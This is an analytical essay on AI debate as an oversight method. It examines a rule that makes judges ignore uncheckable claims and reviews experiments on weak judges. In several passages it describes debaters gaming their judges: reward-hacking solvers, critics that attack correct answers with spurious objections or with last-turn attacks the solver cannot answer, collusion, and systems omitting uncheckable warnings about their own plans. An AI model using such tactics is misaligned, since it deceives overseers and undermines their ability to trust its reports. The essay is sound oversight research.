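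A formal proof can also make a result acceptable when readers cannot follow its written argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. With a Lean proof, he could at least establish that the result was true, though he would still not understand why.

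### Policy and forecasts

A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but most policy disputes are about the assumptions. Suppose a minister claims that a 20 per cent rise in fuel prices will cut consumption by 10 per cent. Lean could confirm that this follows if each 1 per cent increase in price reduces consumption by half a per cent, but somebody would have to study drivers to find out whether they respond that way.

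Many claims also depend on words with no formal definition. A reviewer may have to decide whether a study has a "clear" flaw, and a judge may have to decide whether a plan would give an AI system too much power. Engineers can prove that a program meets a written specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification covers everything that matters. A debate could use Lean for the mathematical subclaims and leave the others to human judges, but the whole argument would then be only as checkable as the subclaims left to the judges.

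Evidence from several countries might support the minister's claim about fuel, provided the studies don't share the same mistake. A forecast about a single event is often harder to support. Someone who predicts that the failure of a particular bank will set off a wider crisis may have to rely on one long story about who owes money to whom and how each lender will react. Past crises provide some evidence, but there may be no past case similar enough to test the forecaster on, and the behaviour of frightened lenders can't be proved in Lean. Even if the forecaster is right, a judge who follows the rule must ignore the prediction.

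## Does debate under the rule favor truth, or only the side with the shorter argument?

A judge who ignores a correct but uncheckable forecast has not believed anything false, but the forecaster was right and still didn't win. Whether a debate like this favours truth depends on what people mean by that. They could mean any of these:

- The claims that the judge accepts are mostly true.
- True claims win more often than false ones.
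- True claims win equally often, however complex the arguments for them are.

The checkability rule can make the judge's acceptances reliable and favor true claims over false ones, but it can't give complex true claims the same chance as simple ones.

### A thousand claims

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 claims, 500 of them true, and debaters have checkable arguments for 300 of the true ones. The judge accepts 95 per cent of those 300 and, by mistake or luck, 2 per cent of the other 700 claims.

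| Claims | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a checkable argument | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| True, without one | 200 | 4 | 196 |
| False | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000 | 299 | 701 |

Of the 299 accepted claims, 289 (about 97 per cent) are true. True claims win 58 per cent of the time and false ones 2 per cent. But true claims without a checkable argument also win only 2 per cent of the time, so being true does not help them win.

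The 97 per cent depends on how many of the claims were true. If only 50 of the 1,000 were true, and 30 of those were checkable, the judge would accept about 48 claims, and only 60 per cent of them would be true. True claims would still win 58 per cent of the time and false ones 2 per cent.

A judge can also be right most of the time without favoring true claims over false ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer, so the judge would usually be right. But the judge would also believe a lie, so the protocol gives the system no reason to be honest.

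They propose measuring the edge directly. Let p be the judge's confidence in the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and let q be the judge's confidence in the false answer after the AI has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

S = ln p − ln q

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, S is about 0.29. For OpenTrust, p and q are both 1, so S is 0. The average of S over many questions can be well above 0 even if S is 0 for every question whose true answer is complex.

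### Why a rejection is not a refutation

In the example, 211 of the 701 rejected claims (about 30 per cent) are true. A judge who treated every rejected claim as false would form 211 false beliefs, compared with 10 from accepting false claims.

A rejection lowers the chance that a claim is true from 50 per cent to 30. It should lower the judge's belief more when true claims of that kind usually have checkable arguments. If all 500 true claims had a checkable argument, only 5 per cent of the rejected claims would be true. If only 100 did, 45 per cent of the rejected claims would be true, so a rejection would be very weak evidence that a claim is false. An acceptance would still be strong evidence that a claim is true, because 91 per cent of the accepted claims would be true.

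For example, if a debater with a computer claims that a four-digit number is not prime but can't name a factor, the claim is almost certainly false, because a true claim of this kind would have a very short proof. But if a debater predicts that a bank's failure will set off a wider crisis and can't prove it, the lack of proof barely lowers the chance that the prediction is true, because nobody could have proved it even if it were true.

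It therefore helps if the judge records why a claim failed. A fatal flaw found by the opponent is stronger evidence against the claim than the fact that nobody could have checked it. Even a claim with a flawed argument may still be true, as the four-colour theorem was when Kempe's proof failed.

### Who wins when no argument counts

Sometimes neither side has an argument that the judge can check. The argument that a banking crisis will happen and the argument that it won't may both be long accounts of how lenders will react. Under the rule, the judge must ignore both, but the rule doesn't determine who wins.

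Suppose this happens with all 700 claims in the example that have no checkable argument behind them, of which 200 are true and 500 are false. Suppose also that the judge's prior, or belief before the debate, favours the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The table compares three defaults, leaving out the few claims that the judge would accept by mistake.

| Default | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right if every claim is reworded as its opposite |
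|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against whoever affirms the claim | 500 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Fall back on the prior | 420 | 280 | 0 | 420 |
| Give no verdict | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 |

Ruling against whoever affirms does well here only because most of these claims are false. If someone rewords each claim as its opposite, so that "the plan is safe" becomes "the plan is not safe", most of them become true and the same default is usually wrong. This default makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other and people have agreed in advance who has to prove what. Criminal courts use it on purpose. If the prosecution can't prove its case, the defendant goes free, even if guilty.

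A judge who falls back on the prior reaches the same verdict regardless of the claim's wording. But the debate then adds nothing, and any prejudice the judge started with determines the verdict.

A judge who gives no verdict avoids false beliefs, but somebody may still have to act. If the question is whether to evacuate a town tonight, no verdict means people stay. So the judge also needs a rule for what to do in the meantime, and that rule can be wrong too.

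Some models of debate don't allow an undecided result. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who must choose between two courses of action, with one debater arguing for each. A debater can always make a "default" move, which amounts to offering no argument. The two sides' winning probabilities must add up to 1 even if both make this move, so the judge can then only toss a coin or favour one side in advance.

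### A debate about ten bolts

A model from 2019 shows how a true answer can lose simply because it takes longer to support. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey call the model feature debate. It works like this:

1. The world is a long list of facts, called features. Both debaters know all of them, and the judge knows only how likely each one is.
2. The judge asks a question whose answer depends on some of the features. Each debater gives an answer between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).
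3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature at a time. They can't usefully lie about a feature, because the judge can check one and would penalise the lie.
4. After N rounds, in which each debater has revealed N features, the judge works out how likely the claim is. The debater whose answer is closer to that probability wins.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the judge ends up believing the truth, because either debater can reveal all of those features alone. If it depends on even one more feature, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

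Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are tight. The judge thinks each bolt has a 50 per cent chance of being tight, but in fact all ten are. The honest debater reveals one tight bolt per round, while the opponent makes irrelevant points. After eight rounds, two bolts remain unchecked, so the judge thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the bridge is safe, which is closer to the false answer, 0, than to the true one, 1. If the bridge had been unsafe, an honest debater could have shown it in one round by pointing to a loose bolt.

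In the paper's worst case, each feature can be any number from 0 to 1, and the claim is true only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. The judge gives the claim a probability of zero until the last of these features is revealed. If the debate is one round too short, the judge will be certain that the claim is false even when it is true.

The bridge result depends on Kovařík and Carey's assumption that the judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which features to reveal. A judge who considered those reasons would notice that the opponent could have won at once by showing a loose bolt, but spent eight turns on paint. Because the opponent knows the state of every bolt, the failure to show a loose one would be strong evidence that the bridge is safe.

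For other questions, silence doesn't help. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten bolts are tight. Until the judge has seen all ten, the chance that the number is odd is 50 per cent, because the last bolt could change the answer. Whichever side is right therefore needs all ten facts to prove it. With only nine rounds, each debater does best by answering 50 per cent, which is always wrong because the number is either odd or even.

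The judge's belief can also swing back and forth. Suppose all ten bolts are loose, but the judge thinks each has only a 1 per cent chance of being loose, and the question is whether the number of loose bolts is odd. At first, the judge thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that it is odd. That rises to 92 per cent after the judge sees one loose bolt, falls to 7 per cent after two, and rises to 93 per cent after three. The debater who speaks last can therefore win with either answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest a test based on this, which is to reverse the order of speakers. If that greatly changes who does better, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

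### Many weak reasons against a few strong ones

The true side can also lose even with much more evidence, if that evidence comes in small pieces. In a version of feature debate with independent evidence, each fact shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true) by a fixed amount, and these shifts add up. Each debater therefore reveals their strongest facts first.

Suppose 100 facts support the truth with a strength of 0.1 each, and three facts point the other way with a strength of 1 each. One weak fact would raise a judge's confidence in the truth from 50 to 52.5 per cent, and one strong fact would lower it from 50 to 27 per cent. All the facts together add up to 10 − 3 = 7 for the truth, which would make the judge 99.9 per cent sure of it. But if each debater can present only one fact per round, the total after five rounds is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and the judge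 gives the truth only an 8 per cent chance. The honest debater needs 31 rounds to get ahead.

If this judge knows that 103 facts bear on the question, the judge can at least tell that the debate was too short. None of the 95 remaining facts can be stronger than the 0.1 that the honest debater has just offered, but together they could still move the total by 9.5, which is more than enough to reverse the result. The judge should therefore not treat 8 per cent as a final answer.

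Heckett and Conitzer describe a way for a judge to measure how much evidence each side has without hearing all of it. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One economist can point to 32 examples and the other to only eight. The politician doesn't know which economist has more and has time to check only four from each, which both can easily supply.

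The politician could first publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and promise to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with eight examples can form 70 different sets, while one with 32 can form 35,960, so the economist with eight holds the highest-ranked set only about 0.2 per cent of the time (70 in 36,030). The ranking has nothing to do with economics, but it works because the side with more examples has more chances to match an arbitrary demand.

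The rule favours truth when the true side has more checkable arguments, which Heckett and Conitzer expect in general. But a true complex claim has no checkable arguments, so the ranking will always favour the other side if that side has even a few accurate but misleading examples.

### Stalling with facts that sound fatal

A dishonest debater can also make a true claim take longer to support. Kovařík and Carey show how to build questions that allow this, by adding an unlikely problem that would make the claim false and an equally unlikely fix that cancels it. The problem and the fix hardly affect the judge's belief in the claim until someone mentions them. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, that belief falls to zero, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix.

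In the bridge debate, the manufacturer might have recalled two batches of bolts, and the owner might have replaced them all. Suppose it takes two receipts per batch to show that the owner replaced the bolts. The dishonest debater needs two turns to mention the recalls, but the honest debater needs four extra turns to answer them. A twelve-round debate was long enough to cover the ten bolts, but not the four receipts as well.

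The checkability rule can limit this tactic if the judge applies it to objections as well as claims. A recall defeats the argument only if nobody replaced the bolts, and with one turn left the honest debater couldn't show that somebody did. A flaw in the objection would probably go unnoticed, so the judge should give the objection no weight. But the judge will then also ignore a late objection about a recall that the owner really did neglect. An honest objector can avoid this by raising the recall early, while the other side still has time to answer.

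### What debaters would learn

Irving and colleagues point out that after training, developers can skip the debate, ask the system a question and use its answer. So the answers a system learns to give matter most. In the original design, the debaters choose what to argue, and both may give the same answer.

Ideally, a debater that knows a true answer will learn to find checkable arguments for it. Some evidence suggests that truth is easier for models to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when arguing for what they believed, although their arguments for the opposite view could be more elaborate and of higher quality. But under the rule, a persuasive argument doesn't help a debater if the judge can't check it and so has to ignore it.

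Pressure from an opponent could also make arguments easier to check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one language model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on an AI judge's ratings.) The critic learned to convince the judge by pointing out steps that the solver had skipped. That gives the solver an incentive to write those steps out, but the solver still took shortcuts late in training. In a separate test without a critic, requiring short numbered steps lowered the solver's accuracy.

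The critic's habit of objecting would cause a problem under the checkability rule, because the judge can't easily tell when an opponent that always objects has found nothing wrong. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver failed to win, so it gained nothing by admitting that a solution was right. Early in training it often conceded. Later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

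A debater can also win by changing its answer. In the eight-round bridge debate, both debaters know that the bridge is safe, but the best answer for each is 25 per cent, because that is what the judge will believe at the end. If one gives the true answer, the other can say 25 per cent and win.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a simple model of how strongly rewards would affect this choice. The chance that a system argues for the true answer is

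1 / (1 + e<sup>−S/β</sup>)

where S is the agent score difference and β measures how loosely the system follows its rewards. With a small β, the system almost always picks the answer that scores better.

Suppose the true answer has a checkable argument, and the judge would be 90 per cent confident in it if the system argued for it, but only 10 per cent confident in the false answer if the system argued for that. S is then about 2.2. The system tells the truth 90 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 99 per cent when β is 0.5.

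Now suppose neither answer has a checkable argument, and the judge falls back on a prior that gives the truth only a 30 per cent chance, so S is about −0.85. The system tells the truth 30 per cent of the time when β is 1, 16 per cent when β is 0.5 and 0.02 per cent when β is 0.1. As β falls, the system follows its rewards more closely and more reliably tells the judge what the judge already believes. If the judge instead ruled against whoever affirms a claim, the system would learn to deny claims.

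Giving no verdict is better in this respect. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores 0 and an undecided debate gives each side 0.5. A true answer that nobody can check or refute scores 0.5. If the opponent refutes a false answer 10 per cent of the time and the debate is otherwise undecided, the false answer scores 0.45 on average, so the debater has a small reason to keep the true one. But a liar who is about to lose has a reason to make the debate so confusing that it ends undecided.

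It is not clear how well this would work in training. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, but these did no better than training without a critic. They say little about those runs, which did not use the checkability rule.

A designer who wants fewer undecided debates could take points from both debaters whenever the judge can't decide. Kovařík and Carey warn that this would encourage collusion. Each debater may gain by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes.

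Rewarding wins can also make debaters overconfident. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. The logarithmic scoring rule mentioned earlier removes this advantage, since the honest debater loses about 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one about 0.18. But the rule can only be applied once someone has found out whether the claim is true, so it can't be used for claims that nobody can check.

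A debater may also learn to make weaker claims. Instead of claiming that White can force checkmate, it could claim that White has more pieces. That is true and anyone can check it, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to play. The same habit could be dangerous when a system recommends a plan. Barnes and Christiano want such a system to tell its supervisors what consequences it expects. But under the rule, the system gets no credit for a warning about its own plan that the judge cannot check. If the warning also makes the judge less likely to approve the plan, the system may learn to leave it out.

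## What do experiments show about judges rejecting correct answers?

Several groups ran debates between language models in 2026. None set out to test the checkability rule, but some of their results show how often a judge rejected correct answers and why.

### Why accuracy can hide a stricter judge

Most of these studies report a judge's performance as a single number, which can hide a change in how hard the judge is to convince. Suppose two judges each assess 100 answers, 50 of them correct. A trusting judge accepts 45 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Both judges are 70% accurate, but the strict judge rejects 20 correct answers and the trusting judge rejects 5.

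| | Trusting judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The strict judge rejects four times as many correct answers as the trusting judge, but the two are equally accurate because the strict judge also rejects more wrong answers. If 80 of the 100 answers had been wrong and the error rates had stayed the same, the strict judge would have been 76 per cent accurate and the trusting judge 58 per cent, even though the strict judge would still have rejected 40 per cent of the correct answers.

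Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. It combines two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. For correct answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

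For the trusting judge, precision is 45/70, recall is 45/50 and F1 is 0.75. The same calculation for wrong answers, using the answers the judge rejects, gives 0.63. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

They chose macro-F1 because most of the answers in their tests were correct, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. In one experiment, 61 per cent of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted them all would have an accuracy of 61 per cent. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.38, because its score for wrong answers would be zero.

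In the comments on a related post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected to this choice because macro-F1 tends to favour a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if they are random. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the scores of random judges with the same acceptance rates as their real ones. In one experiment, the random judges scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 without a critic. The real judges' scores differed by 14 points, so the balance of their verdicts explains little of the gap. The improvements also held when they used Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is zero for any random judge.

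These checks show that the judges became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But as the table shows, readers can't tell from macro-F1 or Youden's J how many correct answers a judge rejects. They need to see the two error rates separately.

### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues publish enough detail to work out both rates. In their debates, a model proposes an answer, and a critic using the same model decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. They tested three pairs of models on up to 976 programming problems with hidden tests, and two other pairs on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

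For comparison, the judge also assessed answers with no discussion, and answers that the proposer had defended without a critic. The paper gives the judge's errors as shares of all cases. The rates below are those shares divided by the share of answers that were correct. The last column shows how often the critic objected to a correct answer.

| Debater / judge | Correct answers rejected: answer alone | With the proposer's defence | With debate | Critic's mistaken objections |
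|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 17% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 35% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 5% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 21% | 16% | 12% | 16% |

These figures are approximate. Each puzzle experiment had only about 75 correct answers, so one verdict changes the rate by more than a percentage point. For the Gemini pair, another table in the paper implies that adding the critic's opening statement reduced rejections by 12 points, not 17. The 16 per cent figure for the smallest judge with a defence comes from a larger set of problems than the rest of its row.

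Debate did not make any of these judges noticeably more likely to reject correct answers. Three of the judges rejected them much less often with a debate than when they saw the answer alone. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29 per cent of the puzzles itself. When it checked an answer without help, it sometimes inferred the wrong rule and rejected a correct answer for not following it.

An explanation from the proposer prevented most of those rejections, but it also made wrong answers more convincing. Opus 4.5 accepted about 41 per cent of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, 70 per cent when the proposer defended them, and 47 per cent in debates. The critic therefore reversed most of that increase without making the judge reject more correct answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the critic cut acceptance of wrong answers from about 61 per cent to 33, while rejections of correct answers stayed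 at 5 per cent.

The results are weaker evidence about critics that are trying to win, because these critics had no training in debate and were free to agree with the proposer. The judges' rejection rates in debate were close to the rates at which the critics made mistaken objections, so the judges may have mostly been following the critics. Elasky and colleagues suspect in their post that much of this was rubber-stamping. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that difference could arise because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which are also harder for the judge.

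A mistaken objection can be hard to dismiss. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand but left out the step that lowered a counter at the end of each loop, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can't run the program has to notice for itself that the trace omits this step.

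Elasky and colleagues do not break down the rejections by problem difficulty or argument length. Comparing the judges gives only weak evidence that they reject more correct answers when problems are harder. When judges saw only the answer, those working on puzzles rejected 17 and 35 per cent of the correct answers, while the two stronger judges working on code rejected about 5 per cent. The puzzles were much harder for the judges to solve. But Opus 4.5 solved more than twice as many puzzles as Gemini 3 Flash and still rejected more correct answers, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

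The post also reports results on competition mathematics, with 721 to 745 problems per model pair. Compared with a proposer's defence alone, debate raised accuracy by 5.0 points for the gpt-oss pair and 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair. The 1.5-point gain for the smaller Qwen pair could have been chance. The post states that debate generally doesn't change how often the judge rejects correct answers, but it gives no separate rate for mathematics.

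### When a judge invents a flaw

Telling a judge to be sceptical can make it reject correct answers for bad reasons. Under the original prompt for the programming problems, judges had to work through an example themselves and treat the proposer's defence as biased. Two other instructions favoured the proposer. Judges could reject a program only after finding a specific input on which it failed, and when in doubt they had to lean towards accepting it, which is the opposite of the checkability rule.

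Elasky and colleagues looked at debates in which both debaters correctly answered that a program worked, but the judge switched from accepting it to rejecting it after the rebuttals. The judge had often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes. One program passed all ten hidden tests, but the judge concluded that it would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python is the last item, and so corrupt the data. The line just before the write prevented this.

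They then removed all four instructions. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when it was given only the answer, and from 0.69 to 0.77 when it was also given the proposer's defence. The score hardly changed in debates. The gpt-oss judge got worse without the instructions, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a format that the software couldn't read.

This experiment can't show which instruction caused the mistakes, because all four changed together and the results for each prompt give macro-F1 instead of separate error rates. But it does point to a danger in applying the checkability rule, since a judge that treats a specific reason as necessary for rejection may make one up when it can't check an argument.

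### Critics that win only by objecting

Training can turn a helpful critic into one that objects to everything. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that lost reward whenever the judge accepted a solution. They used a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them itself.

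With only a solver and a judge, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, because the solver learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. When the researchers rewarded the solver using the known answers instead of the judge, accuracy reached 77.3 per cent. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with the known answers.

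The study scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The score fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The coefficient uses all four combinations of verdict and truth, so it can fall whether a judge becomes too trusting or too strict. But it can't show which happened, and the study does not separately report how often the judge rejected correct answers.

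In preliminary runs, the critic had no word limit, and it soon won almost every debate. Since the solver was often right, the judge must have been rejecting nearly all the correct solutions. For example, if 65 of 100 solutions are correct and the critic wins 95 debates, the judge has rejected at least 60 of the 65 correct solutions. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but the limit could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

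In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say the critic has an advantage because the solver has to write a solution that will survive any criticism, while the critic sees that solution before deciding what to attack. They call this "conservative", because a solver needs an overwhelmingly convincing solution to win. They also admit that the trained critics tried to influence the judge with capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors.

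The judge did not always side with the critic. In one published debate, the solver had correctly found the two values of x that make three expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself when ruling out a third value, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly, although one that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned reasonably well. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too random for the critic to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

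A concurrent project trained Qwen3-30B models to debate solutions to an established set of competition problems, and measured how often the judge rejected correct solutions. In debates with a rebuttal, the share of correct solutions rejected rose during training. It rose steeply when the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and more slowly when the judge was the same model as the debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, even though the solver became more accurate.

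The critic's tactics explain much of this. It learned to describe correct solutions as incomplete and unworthy of being called proofs. In some debates, it first agreed with the solver and then attacked the solution in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The published runs used one random seed and only the two hardest levels of problems, so they don't show whether rejections rose with difficulty. The researchers also did not analyse rejections by length.

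The solver could still improve because its training depended on differences in reward. Suppose a harsh judge accepts only 10 per cent of correct solutions but 2 per cent of wrong ones. A correct solution is still five times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training pushes the solver towards correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues similarly distinguish between accepting a wrong answer, which teaches a model that bad reasoning works, and rejecting a correct one, which only withholds a reward.

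This does little to help someone who relies on the verdict itself, for example to decide whether to approve a plan. It also doesn't help in training when the judge rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, because correct answers then get no more reward than wrong ones.

### Experiments that tracked other outcomes

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, looked at how selection pressure affects a debater without training one. The group took 28 questions from sets of programming problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematics, and generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Most debates used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that the solver should win.

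The researchers then calculated how often a debater's solution would be correct if the debater made several attempts and chose the one the judge liked best. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite without a critic made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic's response made them less convincing and more accurate. On the puzzles, choosing the judge's favourite improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy in formal mathematics.

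The main results give the solver's accuracy and its chance of winning, neither of which shows how often the judge rejected correct solutions. Accuracy is largely unaffected when a judge is harder to convince of every solution, because the debater chooses the solution with the highest score. If a judge halved every score, the debater would still choose the same solution, so the solutions' chances of winning would fall by half but their measured accuracy wouldn't change.

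One of the group's observations suggests that a judge can also be too sceptical of the critic. To save money, the researchers ran the debaters without hidden reasoning. The critic would often announce several flaws, realise they weren't flaws and only then find a real one, by which point the judge had good reason to distrust it.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, where the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. They used Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long stories. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. They trained the estimator directly on those judgments and the prover with reinforcement learning.

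Neither debater learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's behaviour barely changed with training. In a published debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, even though it could read the story.

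Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not lead to honest behaviour in training. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because the prover changed too little in training to show where its rewards would lead. They also acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow. They report no final verdicts, so their results don't show how often the judge rejected correct answers. Nor did they test obfuscated arguments, which are the reason for using this protocol.

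### The price of being easy to check

Requiring arguments to be checkable could also lower accuracy if a solver gets more problems wrong when it has to write for a weaker reader. Early evidence came in 2024 from Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models in prover-verifier games on grade-school mathematics. A "helpful" prover tried to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" prover tried to get it to accept wrong ones. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

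The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check, including for people with limited time, but the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to give correct answers. This loss comes from the prover failing to find right answers, which is different from a judge rejecting them.

Kenton and colleagues found that their solver was less accurate when it had to write short numbered steps, which may be a similar loss. They suspect that following the format left the model with less capacity for reasoning. This is only loose evidence about checkability, because strict limits on step length could make a solution harder to write without making it easier to check.

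Their debate experiments also don't isolate how much accuracy the solver loses when its solutions must be checkable. The solver's accuracy in debate peaked 2.6 points below its accuracy when it was rewarded using known answers, but the judge's mistakes may explain some of that gap. A cleaner comparison would use known answers to reward two copies of the same solver, and require only one of them to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Comparing their accuracy on easy and hard problems would show whether the loss grows with difficulty.

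### How to test the rule directly

Kenton and colleagues gave the judge in their experiments an instruction similar to the checkability rule. The judge could accept facts from an ordinary undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but had to mark a solution as wrong if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, even if the final answer was right. Every version of the judge's prompt included this instruction, so the experiments don't show how many correct answers the judge rejected because of it.

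A direct test would give the same judge matched true and false arguments, with and without the rule. It could use an invented world, as Marcellino's experiments did, and go like this:

1. The researchers write arguments with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 steps that must all be true. They make a copy of each argument and change one fact in the world so that one step of the copy is false.
2. A debater defends each argument, and a critic disputes it. The judge can look up any 20 steps.
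3. In half of the debates, neither debater can see the facts, so nobody knows where a flaw would be. In the other half, the critic can see them, and the judge knows this.
4. The judge gets either no special instruction, the checkability rule, or a general instruction to be strict.

The table shows what should happen when neither debater can see the facts, assuming that a judge without the rule accepts any argument in which its 20 checks find no flaw. With the rule, the judge requires a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw if there is one.

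| Steps | Chance of finding the flaw | False arguments accepted without the rule | True arguments rejected with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 2% | 98% | 100% |

When the critic can see the facts, a judge following the rule should accept true arguments of any length. The critic can point to any real flaw, and the judge can confirm it with one look-up. The critic gains nothing by inventing a flaw, because the judge can check that too.

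This distinguishes a judge that follows the rule from one that is merely harder to convince. A stricter judge would also reject some true 16-step arguments, and some long ones that an informed critic had failed to refute. Results under the general instruction to be strict show how large that effect is. The researchers should also ask the judge to estimate its chance of finding a flaw, since the rule depends on that estimate.

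The design has 48 combinations of length, truth, critic and instruction. Measuring each acceptance rate to within about 5 percentage points would require about 385 verdicts per combination, or 18,500 in all. A debate between the larger Qwen models cost Elasky and colleagues about 6 cents. At that price, the whole test would cost about $1,100, although the longest arguments would cost more.

Invented facts make it easy to hide a flaw, but real arguments don't consist of facts that a judge can look up one at a time. A second test could use written proofs of theorems that also have machine-checked proofs. Researchers would plant errors in copies of the written proofs and measure how often the critic finds them. They could then compare long proofs in which the critic nearly always finds the error with equally long ones in which it usually misses the error. The rule should reject only the second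 group. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so this test could make the critic look more reliable than it is.

Both tests use fixed arguments, so they would measure how many true arguments the judge rejects before debaters can adapt to the rule. To find out how much of this loss is avoidable, the researchers would also have to train debaters under the rule and measure how often they find a checkable argument for the same true claim.

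## How strict should the judge be?

Tests like these would show how many true claims a judge rejects, but not whether that is too many. That depends on how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one.

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true. Let A be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting costs (1 − p)A on average and rejecting costs pR, so accepting is cheaper when

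p > A / (A + R)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge should accept a claim when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. That threshold rises to 90 per cent if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and falls to 10 per cent if the reverse holds.

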